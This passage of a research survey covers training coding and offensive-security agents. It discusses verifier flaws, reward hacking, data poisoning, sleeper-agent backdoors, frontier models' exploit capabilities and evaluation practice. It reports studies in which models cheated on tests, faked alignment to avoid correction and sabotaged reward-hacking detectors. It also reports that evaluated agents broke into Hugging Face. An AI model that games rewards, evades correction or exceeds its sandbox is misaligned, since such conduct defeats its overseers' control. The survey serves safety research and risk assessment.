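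The teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, produced more than a million trajectories. The first filter removed the roughly 35% in which the teacher broke the rules by trying to run code. Other filters removed trajectories that made no change, used too many steps, edited test files, or had repeated tool errors. The final set has 300,000 trajectories for 150,000 tasks. None of the filters checked whether the repair worked. The teacher resolves 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it can't run code, so if the training tasks are of similar difficulty, about four in ten of these trajectories end in a wrong repair.

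The second stage, SWE-HERO, added execution feedback by letting the teacher run tests in full containers. This produced 13,200 trajectories, one per task. Ludwig and colleagues kept the unsuccessful ones because the set was small.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-ZERO only | 300,000 | 57.5% |
| SWE-HERO only | 13,200 | 55.7% |
| SWE-ZERO, then SWE-HERO | 313,200 | 62.2% |

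Adding the second stage to the first raised the score by 4.7 points, and adding the first to the second raised it by 6.5, so the model evidently learned something from each stage that it did not learn from the other. The smaller models gained somewhat more from the second stage, 5.9 points at 7B and 6.3 at 14B.

The first stage mattered most for programming languages outside the training tasks, which were all in Python. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the model trained with both stages scored 44.1%, compared with 30.8% for the model trained with only the second. This is probably because the first stage covers a wider range of tasks, with more than ten times as many as the second.

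The second stage seems to have taught the model to use feedback. When Ludwig and colleagues stopped the fully trained 32B model from running code during the test, it scored 57.7%, almost the same as the model trained with only the first stage. Nearly all of the second stage's benefit appeared only when the model could run code.

As with CTF-Dojo, data from working environments was more effective per example. Training on 13,200 trajectories with execution worked almost as well as training on 300,000 without it. The execution-free set had about 23 times as many trajectories but perhaps 14 times as much text, because its trajectories are about 40% shorter. Adding execution-free data also helps less as the dataset grows. In a separate experiment with the 14B model, increasing the number of tasks from 4,000 to 150,000 raised the score from 42.1% to 49.1%, and most of that gain came before 32,000.

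Ludwig and colleagues present the first stage as a way to avoid the cost of containers, and the results support that. The results don't show whether more data could replace what execution adds. Testing that would take a third run with 300,000 execution-based trajectories on the same tasks, which the method is designed to avoid.

### Skipping the check on success

SERA tests more directly whether the attempts a student imitates have to be correct. Shen and colleagues begin with a randomly chosen function in a repository and tell a teacher model, in vague terms, that there is some kind of problem related to it. The teacher makes a change and then writes a description of it in the style of a developer's request. In a second session, the teacher has only the description and tries to reproduce the change. The check compares the two sets of edited lines:

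r = (lines in both changes) / (lines in the first change)

If the first change contains four lines and the second reproduces three of them, r is 0.75. The researchers call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if r is between 0 and 1, and unverified if r is 0. An r of 1 doesn't prove that the second change is correct, because the first may be wrong. The agent can run code in a real container throughout, but judging the result doesn't require a test suite.

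Shen and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on trajectories selected at four thresholds of r, from 0 to 1. With up to 7,400 training trajectories, all four models did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Training on trajectories from the first session, which have no reference to compare with, worked about as well. The researchers' explanation is that a student can learn from a trajectory how to interpret a request, find its way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, even if the final repair is wrong.

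This is good evidence that strict agreement between two attempts isn't worth requiring. No group went through a test suite, however, so it doesn't compare tested repairs with untested ones. The threshold of zero also seems to admit trajectories with any amount of overlap, in which case the "unverified" group contains many good ones.

Two other comparisons do involve test suites, and neither shows a clear advantage for running tests, though the tasks differ between the projects. With the same teacher and 4,776 trajectories each, Qwen3-32B scored 30.0% when trained on SERA's hard-verified data and 25.3% when trained on SWE-smith's test-verified data. SWE-smith does better with an older base model, for which Shen and colleagues say it was optimised. Part of the training mixture from BugPilot, another project that uses tests, gave a score of 49.9%, while SERA's data gave 48.5% with about 9% fewer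 trajectories.

The best SERA model scored 49.5%, close to Devstral-Small-2's 50.0% with the same context limit. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches SWE-smith's performance at 1/57 of the cost, and a reinforcement-learning project's performance at 1/26. Only part of the saving comes from skipping tests. SWE-smith generated its trajectories with a commercial Claude model at about $0.52 each, while SERA's main teachers were open-weight models that the researchers could run themselves.

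When they specialised a model to one repository, they still discarded first-session trajectories with very large edits or very long outputs, and this significantly improved the results. Filtering by edit size and output length may therefore matter more than filtering for success.

The Terminal-Universe experiments, which used real test suites, are consistent with this. Discarding failed attempts made almost no difference on the simpler tasks, where 72% of attempts had passed. It may have helped a little on the harder tasks, where only about half had passed, even though it halved the data. Filtering removes bad examples, but it also shrinks the dataset and shifts it toward easy tasks, so it should help overall only when failures are common.

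In CTF-Dojo, even the teachers fail most attempts, so a student trained on every attempt would mostly imitate agents that never found the flag. None of the studies above tested unfiltered data when teachers fail this often. Results from software repair are a poor guide to this case because strong teachers there succeed more often than not.

Wu, Li and colleagues argue for strict checks on terminal tasks. They criticise Nex-N1, an earlier project that used language models to judge simulated interactions, because success at a terminal depends on details that appear only at run time, such as installed packages and the exact state of files. Their own checks inspect the container's final state, regardless of which commands the agent used, and they describe this strictness as critical to the later gains. However, language models also wrote those checks. Human quality scores for a sample of the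 tasks were mostly above 5.5 out of 8, which is decent but imperfect, so some of the discarded attempts were probably correct.

The need for a verifier also depends on the training method. In imitation, most of the quality comes from a strong teacher, and the verifier only removes some of the teacher's mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't work without a verifier, because the verifier supplies the whole training signal. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers, who have no stronger teacher to copy, may have to rely on reinforcement learning. Cheap unverified data is therefore more useful for catching up with the best models than for overtaking them.

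### When the verifier is wrong

Running a test suite doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks human reviewers had already checked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

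Developers build many training environments the same way, using the tests that came with a human fix. Those tests may check for specific error wording or a function name that isn't in the bug report. Automated pipelines produce far more tasks than people can review, so their tests are unlikely to be more reliable than those of a benchmark that people checked by hand.

A test that rejects correct repairs does more harm in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning, where it only wastes good examples. Suppose a model attempts a repair eight times and four attempts are correct, but the tests reject two of the correct ones because of a detail the bug report left out. GRPO then gives those two the same negative advantage as the four wrong repairs. Training makes the two correct repairs less likely and rewards the model for guessing details that the bug report omits.

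A test that accepts wrong repairs is more dangerous, because the model can learn to exploit it. The share of false successes stays constant in a fixed set of recorded trajectories, but it grows during reinforcement learning, because rewarding each false success makes the behaviour behind it more frequent. Qwen3-Coder-Next came to download published fixes more often in this way. All the trajectories with these downloads came from real environments and passed the verifier, so they were execution-verified by the usual definition.

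To prevent the same shortcut, Ludwig and colleagues deleted every later version of the code from their repositories before the teacher began. They also point out that developers of comparable models often publish scores without saying whether they had ruled it out.

### Wider effects of learning to cheat

Reward hacking can also affect what a model does outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. Anthropic researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments they knew to be vulnerable, taken from Anthropic's own training runs. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

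At about the same point in training, the model also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing a test suite. It was more willing to cooperate with malicious users, and it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about how to avoid correction. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the software in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions restored good behaviour in chat, but problems remained in agentic tasks.

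The researchers had primed the model with the cheating methods and chosen environments where they would work, so the results don't show how often this happens in normal training. But they do show that a faulty verifier can do more harm than causing a few wrong repairs. Preventing the cheating avoided the wider effects, as did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also worked. The model still cheated, but this didn't affect its other behaviour, apparently because it no longer associated the cheating with wrongdoing.

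### Deliberately corrupted data

Execution can show that a trajectory solved its task, but not that it did nothing else. An attacker could contribute trajectories that pass every test and also teach the model a hidden behaviour. Large pipelines use a lot of material from strangers. Wu, Li and colleagues collected about 900,000 public repositories, and Cyber-Zero relies on thousands of write-ups by competition participants. Neither project has reported any tampering, but there is too much material to check by hand.

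An attacker may need only a small amount of corrupted data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 corrupted documents in the training data were enough to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The largest model needed no more corrupted documents than the smallest, though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The researchers found a similar pattern when they corrupted fine-tuning data. The backdoors were simple, and a more complicated behaviour might require more examples.

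None of these studies tested whether the number carries over to agent trajectories. If it does, 250 trajectories would be less than 0.1% of a set like SWE-ZERO's. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the set would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 250, but might not recognise it, since a well-made example looks like ordinary work.

Several checks reduce the risk. Developers can record where each example came from, so that they can exclude a suspicious source and everything derived from it. They can generate trajectories with a trusted teacher instead of accepting finished ones, which gives an attacker less control over what the student imitates. Monitoring the whole environment, not only the result the verifier inspects, can reveal actions the task didn't require. Developers can also compare models trained with and without a source, although a backdoor may stay hidden if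 the test never includes its trigger.

Repairing a model after training is less dependable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models, and standard safety training often failed to remove them.

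## Where the gains of offensive-security agents come from

An offensive-security agent can improve through a better general model, training on security tasks, a better scaffold, or a larger token budget. Published scores usually reflect several of these at once, since a new model tends to come with a new scaffold and a larger token budget. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to changing one factor at a time, and their results depend heavily on how capable the model already was.

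### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it as a general-purpose language model that performs well across the board and is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

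Mythos Preview moved well beyond earlier models in developing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to do something the software should prevent. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Automatic checks grade how much control each exploit gains. Every model worked in the same scaffold with a limit of 300 turns. Mythos Preview reached the highest grade on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting two variants of the scaffold, and no other model reached it under those conditions.

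ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws and allows two hours per attempt. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, did so in 15. Both ran in Claude Code with the same prompts, so the difference comes from the model. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but ExploitBench's developers verified the results on their benchmark.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides independent evidence. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 runs. It couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems,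 because it got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computers.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested a few weeks later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, so the capability wasn't limited to one developer's models.

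In both ranges, the agent starts inside the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### What counts as general improvement

In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic writes that the model's "strength in cybersecurity is a direct result of that broader capability", meaning its ability to code and work as an agent. The company reasons that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find and fix vulnerabilities. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* similarly says that the dangers emerged "not from any specialized cyber training" but from improvements that every leading laboratory is pursuing.

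If this is right, a developer can produce a strong offensive agent without intending to. But the statement doesn't identify which part of training caused the gains. Developers improve coding and autonomy partly by training models in executable environments, and Anthropic's study of reward hacking used coding environments from its production training. An agent that repairs a bug has to find the responsible code, work out which input triggers the fault, and run the program to check. Finding a vulnerability involves much of the same work. Training on ordinary software tasks is therefore a plausible cause of the security gains, along with a larger or better pretrained model.

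The statement also doesn't rule out that a broad training mixture included some security tasks, since a developer could include a small number and still reasonably call the model general-purpose. Settling the matter would require comparing copies of the model trained with and without each ingredient, which would be very expensive at this scale.

Trends across many models give the general account some support. AISI measures a security time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It fixes the budget at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, so changes in the horizon come mainly from the models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. If the same improvements drove both, the rates should be similar, but developers may also have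 expanded security and software training at a similar pace. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the security trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

SWE-agent-LM's poor security results suggest that training on code isn't enough by itself. Its training on bug repairs was small and narrow, whereas a frontier model trains on many kinds of task in many scaffolds. If coding practice does produce security skill, the practice probably has to be that broad.

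### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an outside group could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on compute but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this group, they further trained gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two versions, with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods. For security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a working terminal and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

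The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on these challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both scored below o3, an OpenAI model from the same year. On five small cyber ranges, all the models scored 0% unless the researchers gave them hints.

Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to raise the security scores. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by an early version of o3. They also built a scaffold in which the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose the best. Neither added more than four points, and the paper describes fine-tuning on examples and scaffolding as "minimally effective".

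Repeated attempts helped more, but Wallace and colleagues estimated from a curve fitted to the results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The failure analysis helps explain why training achieved so little. In the biology half of the study, much of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. Neither mattered for the security tasks. The original model never refused them, and according to an automated classifier, the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

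Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent and had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged how long a command could run, waited on slow commands, mishandled tools, ignored hints, or gave up on a promising approach too early. Because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that another round of training on security tasks changed so little.

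This is the best evidence that security training adds little to a model that has already learned to work as an agent, but it isn't conclusive. The training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were basic, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more structured ones, such as EnIGMA, had helped in other studies. They also computed the margins of error for pass@12, which would show little improvement if a model solved the same challenges more reliably on the first attempt.

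### A small model trained on one task

Training had a much larger effect on a small model with a narrow task. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) studied Linux privilege escalation, in which an agent starts with an ordinary user account and tries to gain full control of the machine. The researchers wanted an agent that an organisation could run on its own hardware, so that sensitive data would never leave that hardware.

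Training started with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, which first learned to imitate successful attempts by a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then practised through reinforcement learning. The practice machines shared no passwords, file locations or other specific details with the test machines. The test had 12 scenarios with ten runs each, and every model used the same scaffold. A round is one call to the model plus the commands it requests.

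| Model | Solved within 20 rounds | Inference cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| Qwen3 4B, after imitation | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| Qwen3 4B, after reinforcement learning | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | About $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

The 52.5-point rise from the first row to the third must come from training, since nothing else changed. With five rounds, the trained model solved 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen3 14B, an untrained model from the same family with more than three times as many parameters, solved only 51.7% within 20 rounds.

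The gain was confined to the types of weakness the model had practised. Ten of the scenarios involved types that appeared in training, and the model solved all ten in every run. It also solved every run of an eleventh scenario, which the original model could already do. Normann and colleagues kept the type of weakness in the twelfth scenario out of training, and the model solved that scenario in 2 of 10 runs. Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model with no such training, solved it in all ten. One withheld type is weak evidence, but it suggests that success on unfamiliar weaknesses depends on knowledge the model already has.

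CTF-Dojo left open whether students benefit from trajectories in which the teacher had hints. Normann and colleagues trained students on equal numbers of trajectories from teachers that could and couldn't see the solution. When the trajectories kept the teacher's full reasoning, students solved 73.2% of validation runs if their teacher couldn't see the solution and 65.2% if it could. A teacher that knows the solution can skip exploration that its student will need. But when the reasoning was shortened, students whose teacher could see the solution did slightly better, 60.2% to 58.2%.

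Training the final model cost an estimated $121 in GPU time, not counting the experiments that led to it. Normann and colleagues calculate that it pays for itself after about 700 successes, compared with using Claude Opus 4.7. Against the cheapest alternative, the comparison is much less favourable:

```
saving per success, compared with the teacher:  0.00469 − 0.00213 = $0.00256
break-even:                                     121.08 / 0.00256  = about 47,000 successes
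```

The teacher is also slightly more reliable, so the small model's main advantage is that it fits on a consumer graphics card.

The difference from gpt-oss probably has several causes. The small model had much more to learn about working as an agent, and its teacher succeeded in almost every run. Its task was narrow, with a nearly unlimited supply of practice machines, whereas gpt-oss had 264 challenges spread across many kinds of security work. The Qwen3 models in CTF-Dojo also started with low scores and improved with security training. The studies suggest that security training can raise a weak model to the level of stronger ones on familiar tasks, but they don't show it making a strong model better than the best existing models.

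### Rewarding the right bug

Some developers now also train large general models on security tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of open-weight models, describes training them to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The agent receives a program and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Xiaomi considers this a foundation for other offensive skills. Public records contain tens of thousands of confirmed examples.

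The verifier is hard to get right because a large program can crash in dozens of ways. A check that accepts any crash will often reward the agent for triggering a different and easier bug. Suppose the model makes eight attempts. One triggers the described flaw, three trigger an unrelated crash, and four do nothing. GRPO would assign these advantages under the two checks:

| Attempts | Any crash counts | Only the described flaw counts |
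|---|---|---|
| 1 that triggers the described flaw | +1.00 | +2.65 |
| 3 that trigger another crash | +1.00 each | −0.38 each |
| 4 that do nothing | −1.00 each | −0.38 each |

With the lenient check, three-quarters of the reward goes to the wrong behaviour. The easy crash becomes more common as training continues, until all eight attempts produce it. The model then learns nothing more from the task, although its training score is perfect. It has learned to ignore the description, which the task was meant to teach it to use.

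A common check runs an agent's input on the program before and after the flaw was fixed, and accepts the input if only the older version crashes. Xiaomi's researchers found that this check accepts some wrong inputs and rejects some correct ones. If the fix was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and is rejected. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result. Language models used as judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi instead compares each crash with the original bug report under fixed rules, so the same input always gets the same result.

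ExploitGym found that capable agents often capture flags without using the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157, so about 31% came through a different one. For Opus 4.6, that proportion was 21 of 36, or 58%. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but rewarding every flag in training would teach the model to look for the easiest route instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

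Scores on Xiaomi's in-house security test rose during reinforcement learning, but security tasks made up only 4% of the training mixture, while coding made up 68%. Over the same training, the larger model's score on the DeepSWE coding tasks rose from 58.4% to 72.6%. Better coding may account for part of the security gain, which would be consistent with Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview. Separating the effect of the security tasks from that of better coding would take a second run without the security tasks, and the reinforcement learning alone cost $2.6 million for the larger model.

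Xiaomi also trained its models in several simple scaffolds and tested their coding in three others, Codex, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The average score in these three rose from about 50% to 66% over training. The earlier evidence from Qwen3-Coder-Next did not show a substantial gain in scaffolds absent from training. If security skills transfer in the same way, someone who downloads such a model can use it in their own scaffold and keep much of the benefit of its training.

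### Changing the scaffold alone

Normann and colleagues also ran a test that changed only each model's instructions. They used the original detailed prompt and two alternatives, and ran each combination of model and prompt 240 times.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 21.7% | 42.1% | 20.4 points |
| Qwen3 4B, after imitation | 75.8% | 80.8% | 5.0 points |
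| Qwen3 4B, after reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 91.7% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.1% | 82.5% | 5.4 points |

A detailed prompt nearly doubled the original model's score but made little difference after training. Training seems to have taught the model much of what the detailed prompt supplied. Even the best prompt left the original model at least 46 points behind the fully trained one. However, the test changed only the prompt's wording, and better tools or memory might have closed more of the gap.

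ExploitBench allows a rough comparison between the effects of the model and the scaffold. Only two models on its leaderboard reached the highest grade on any of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview did so on 21 flaws with the shared scaffold. The other model did so on 2, and Cheng and colleagues note that it needed a proprietary scaffold. A different scaffold might have helped that model more, but the gap between the two models is so large that the choice of scaffold is unlikely to explain most of it.

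Some scaffold features do little by themselves but make other gains possible. When AISI gave agents very large token budgets, it added a compaction tool. Without one, an agent may not be able to use tens of millions of tokens.

### Spending more tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate:

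success(B) ≈ success(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

Here B is the budget, B₀ is a smaller starting budget, and *g* is the gain from each doubling. In AISI's example, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. The budget increase is about 4.6 doublings, so *g* would be about 5.4 points. Another 5.4 points would take a further 50 million tokens per attempt.

Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

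Older models gained much less from large budgets than those released from November 2025 onwards, even with the same type of scaffold. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that an older Qwen model gained little from longer attempts on the harder challenges. AISI concludes that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, but says it can't measure precisely how much the scaffold contributes.

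Later measurements in AISI's *More compute, more capability* make it possible to compare the effects of model and budget. They use the 80% time horizon:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The strongest models at the time | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Moving to the stronger models multiplied the horizon by about 3 at the small budget and 3.5 at the large one. Increasing the budget 20-fold multiplied it by 6 or 7. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at AISI's earlier rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain because the longest task in the test takes an expert only 12 hours and the best models solve nearly all the long tasks.

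On longer attacks, an agent may need both a strong model and a large budget. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Opus 4.6 never finished it even with 100 million. There is therefore no single way to divide Mythos Preview's success between the model and the budget, because taking away either one would have left no completed attacks.

The privilege-escalation study shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. DeepSeek V3.2, an untrained comparison model, solved 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60, so it could evidently do most of the tasks, but slowly. On the withheld type of weakness, the trained 4B model improved only from 2 to 3 successes in 10 with more rounds. More rounds help an agent that is making progress, but they can't easily make up for knowledge it lacks.

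### Who can make which changes

A frontier laboratory can pretrain a new model, train it in many executable environments, adapt the scaffold and pay for long runs. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview came from changes to the model that outsiders couldn't have made. Such gains don't always require a new product, since AISI found stronger results in a later version of the same model. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models with similar abilities would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. This is a developer's forecast, but GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones makes it more credible.

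A group with open weights and some compute can't repeat the pretraining, so the base model largely determines what it can achieve. It can still make a small model very reliable at one well-defined task for a few hundred dollars if it has a good teacher, plenty of practice environments and a verifier that accepts only the right result. Spending far more doesn't guarantee a broad gain, as the gpt-oss study found. The group benefits most when someone publishes a stronger base model, which gives it general improvements it didn't pay for. The original developer can't take back those weights or add safeguards to copies that others already have.

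A user who reaches a model only through an interface can write a scaffold and buy more tokens. Both may achieve little with a weak model, but a larger budget can reveal abilities in a strong model that a short test would miss. This makes access to the model more important than skill at building scaffolds. Price is also a limit, since a run of 30 million tokens with Mythos Preview would cost at least $750 before discounts at the rates listed on Anthropic's page. The provider can also refuse requests or close the account, which would leave the user without the model's help.

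Interface access can also help someone train their own model. Normann and colleagues collected their teacher's trajectories through a commercial service and used them to train a small model that runs on a single consumer graphics card without further access to the service.

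## What follows for assessing offensive capability

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before knowing which scaffolds, budgets and further training other people will use with it. A security score shows what one agent did in one set-up. The risk depends on the best result an attacker could get:

```
measured score = S(w₀, s₀, B₀)
relevant score = the highest S(w, s, B) over all the weights w, scaffolds s
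                 and budgets B that an attacker could use
```

An attacker who could also use the tested set-up could score at least as high as the measured result, apart from chance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, accordingly treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

This is a lower bound for the test tasks only, and real attacks may be harder. For example, AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders. A model's score can also overstate its skill if the tasks were in its training data or if it found an unintended route to the flag.

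### Allowing for later gains

Assessors can run the model in several scaffolds, including a plain loop and one suited to the model, instead of adding a fixed margin to its score to allow for better scaffolds. A fixed margin would be guesswork because the elicitation gap ranges from almost nothing to tens of points. Assessors should pick the best scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another, since the highest of several scores is partly luck. To estimate what future scaffolds might add, they can rerun an older model in today's scaffolds and compare the result with its score at release.

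Assessors need to measure how a model's success rate changes with its inference budget. Suppose two models each solve 30% of tasks with 2 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds 1 percentage point for one model and 5 for the other. Assessors who tested only at 2 million tokens would rate the models as equally dangerous, but at 64 million tokens one would solve 35% of tasks and the other 55%.

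Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and rounds until the results level off, and show that they have. In the earlier evaluations they surveyed, OpenAI measured success within 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic within 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American AI safety institutes used 10 attempts for o1 and varied the number of rounds up to 100. None of these evaluations tried prompt refinement, workflow refinement or self-training.

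Testing newer models until their scores level off may be unaffordable, since their scores on AISI's tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. In that case, assessors can publish the curve of scores against tokens, with the price at each point, and state where they stopped. Wei and colleagues also want separate assessments for targets that an attacker can reset and targets that allow only one attempt.

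If the developer will publish the weights, assessors also need to try fine-tuning the model before release. Under its framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and in the best available scaffolds, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights.

Even with all these allowances, a test may not settle whether a model is dangerous, in which case OpenAI sometimes assumes that it is. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had. OpenAI already assumed a capable scaffold in this rating, since it described a model that, "with the right tools and access", can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems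 without a person guiding each step.

Thorough testing carries its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the incident as a reason not to rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings and considers it responsible to train them without live internet access.

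### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss barely raised the model's security scores. OpenAI had asked METR and other outside reviewers to examine the fine-tuning method, and METR published its account in October 2025.

OpenAI ran experiments to find out whether a malicious group could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past the "High" threshold, the level below Critical, in biology and chemistry or in security. A model reaches High in security if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

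OpenAI required each of METR's recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the elicitation or add evaluations, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. At first, METR received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI had fine-tuned with the same method.

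METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent:

- check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in biology procedures
- fine-tune on biology data more like that test
- show how biology and security results change with more inference compute
- state what compute, expertise and data the imagined attackers have
- separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability
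- explain the criteria for rating a model High

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out the first five and partly addressed the last. The check on ProtocolQA mattered because an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. In response to the request for inference curves, OpenAI published them for only one evaluation.

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of its seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of its six on further evaluations. The review is therefore better evidence that OpenAI tried hard to elicit the model's abilities than that it tested a wide enough range of them.

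The biggest remaining uncertainty was about the thresholds. OpenAI first told METR that it rates models holistically. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI tested the model, but they can't tell how close the results came to the level that would have changed its decision.

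METR also wasn't asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or about a company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights, so that someone with little money could start from the improved version.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the study. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

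### When OpenAI tests a model again

OpenAI has two frameworks with different rules for retesting. The Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) is the company's own policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company meets legal requirements. It covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and publicly summarizes how OpenAI follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

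| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework, as applied to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new assessment | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| Regular check | No set interval | A decision every six months on updating the report for the most capable models |
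| Scaffolds | Tests use the best available; OpenAI monitors later progress and reassesses "as needed" | Progress adds uncertainty; new integrations into OpenAI's systems can require an update |
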